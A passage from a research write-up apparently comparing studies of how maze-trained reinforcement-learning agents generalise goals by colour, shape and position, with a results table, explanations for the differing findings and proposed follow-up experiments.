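| Full model | 0.151 | 0.185 | 87.7% |
| Ignores order | 0.153 | 0.202 | 87.1% |
| Last stage only | 0.204 | 0.264 | 77.3% |
| Equal probabilities | 0.368 | 0.378 | – |

The full model's accuracy falls to 79.0% when the evaluation leaves out the possibility that the agent reaches neither object.

Earlier training matters, since the model that uses only the last stage does much worse. Accounting for the order of the stages improves the overall fit only a little. One reason is that only 40 of the 96 two-stage agents without a second object in the maze had goals that shared exactly one feature. Brown and Young also suggest that their model may not yet fully capture the effects of order.

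They trained each agent with a single seed and argue that the many combinations of goals serve a similar purpose to repeated runs. This is reasonable for averages over many agents, but less convincing for individual cases such as the agent trained on the red diamond and then the red cross, because agents with different seeds varied so much in the yellow-line maze.

### Why the two sets of results differ

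The clearest difference is how well the agents could see shapes. Brown and Young drew every square of the maze at 16 by 16 pixels, while the lines and gems in the original yellow-line maze shrank to a few pixels or vanished. This can't be the whole explanation, because most agents in the 5 by 5 maze with textured backgrounds also chose the yellow gem over the red line, even though the shapes were visible.

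Colour encoding probably matters as well. The floor in Brown and Young's mazes has to differ from the black walls, and if it is white, a red cross and a blue cross both appear as dark crosses in the green channel. A network that uses this channel can recognise a cross in either colour, which would look like a preference for shape. On a black background, a red line and a blue line appear in separate channels.

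The networks and the available shapes also differed, and no experiment has changed these factors one at a time. Each paper measured how particular networks responded to particular objects on a particular background. Neither measured a general preference between colour and shape, so the two papers don't really contradict each other.

### Adding position to the list of features

Brown and Young always put the objects in random places, but their method could also measure the strength of position on the same scale as that of red or the cross. Researchers could train agents on a red cross that is always in the top right corner, then test them with the red cross elsewhere and the corner either empty or occupied by another object. The model would need an extra feature for the corner, and the test would have to record visits to an empty corner as an outcome.

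Repeating this with all 12 objects would test the salience explanation, as would varying the brightness of the cheese. If that explanation is right, agents should go to the corner more often after training on a black diamond than on a red cross.

Researchers could also use these mazes to run the test of training order that the learning-speed explanation needs. They would train the agent with the red cross in random places first, then with it fixed in the corner. Reversing the two stages would test whether an earlier preference persists. The agent should then keep some attraction to the corner, as the agent trained on the blue diamond kept its preference for blue.

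However, these mazes might exaggerate the strength of position, because they are all the same size and the corner is always in the same part of the picture. In addition, about 98% of the network's weights are in its location-specific dense layer. Including mazes of several sizes would show how much of the corner's strength depends on its fixed place in the picture.
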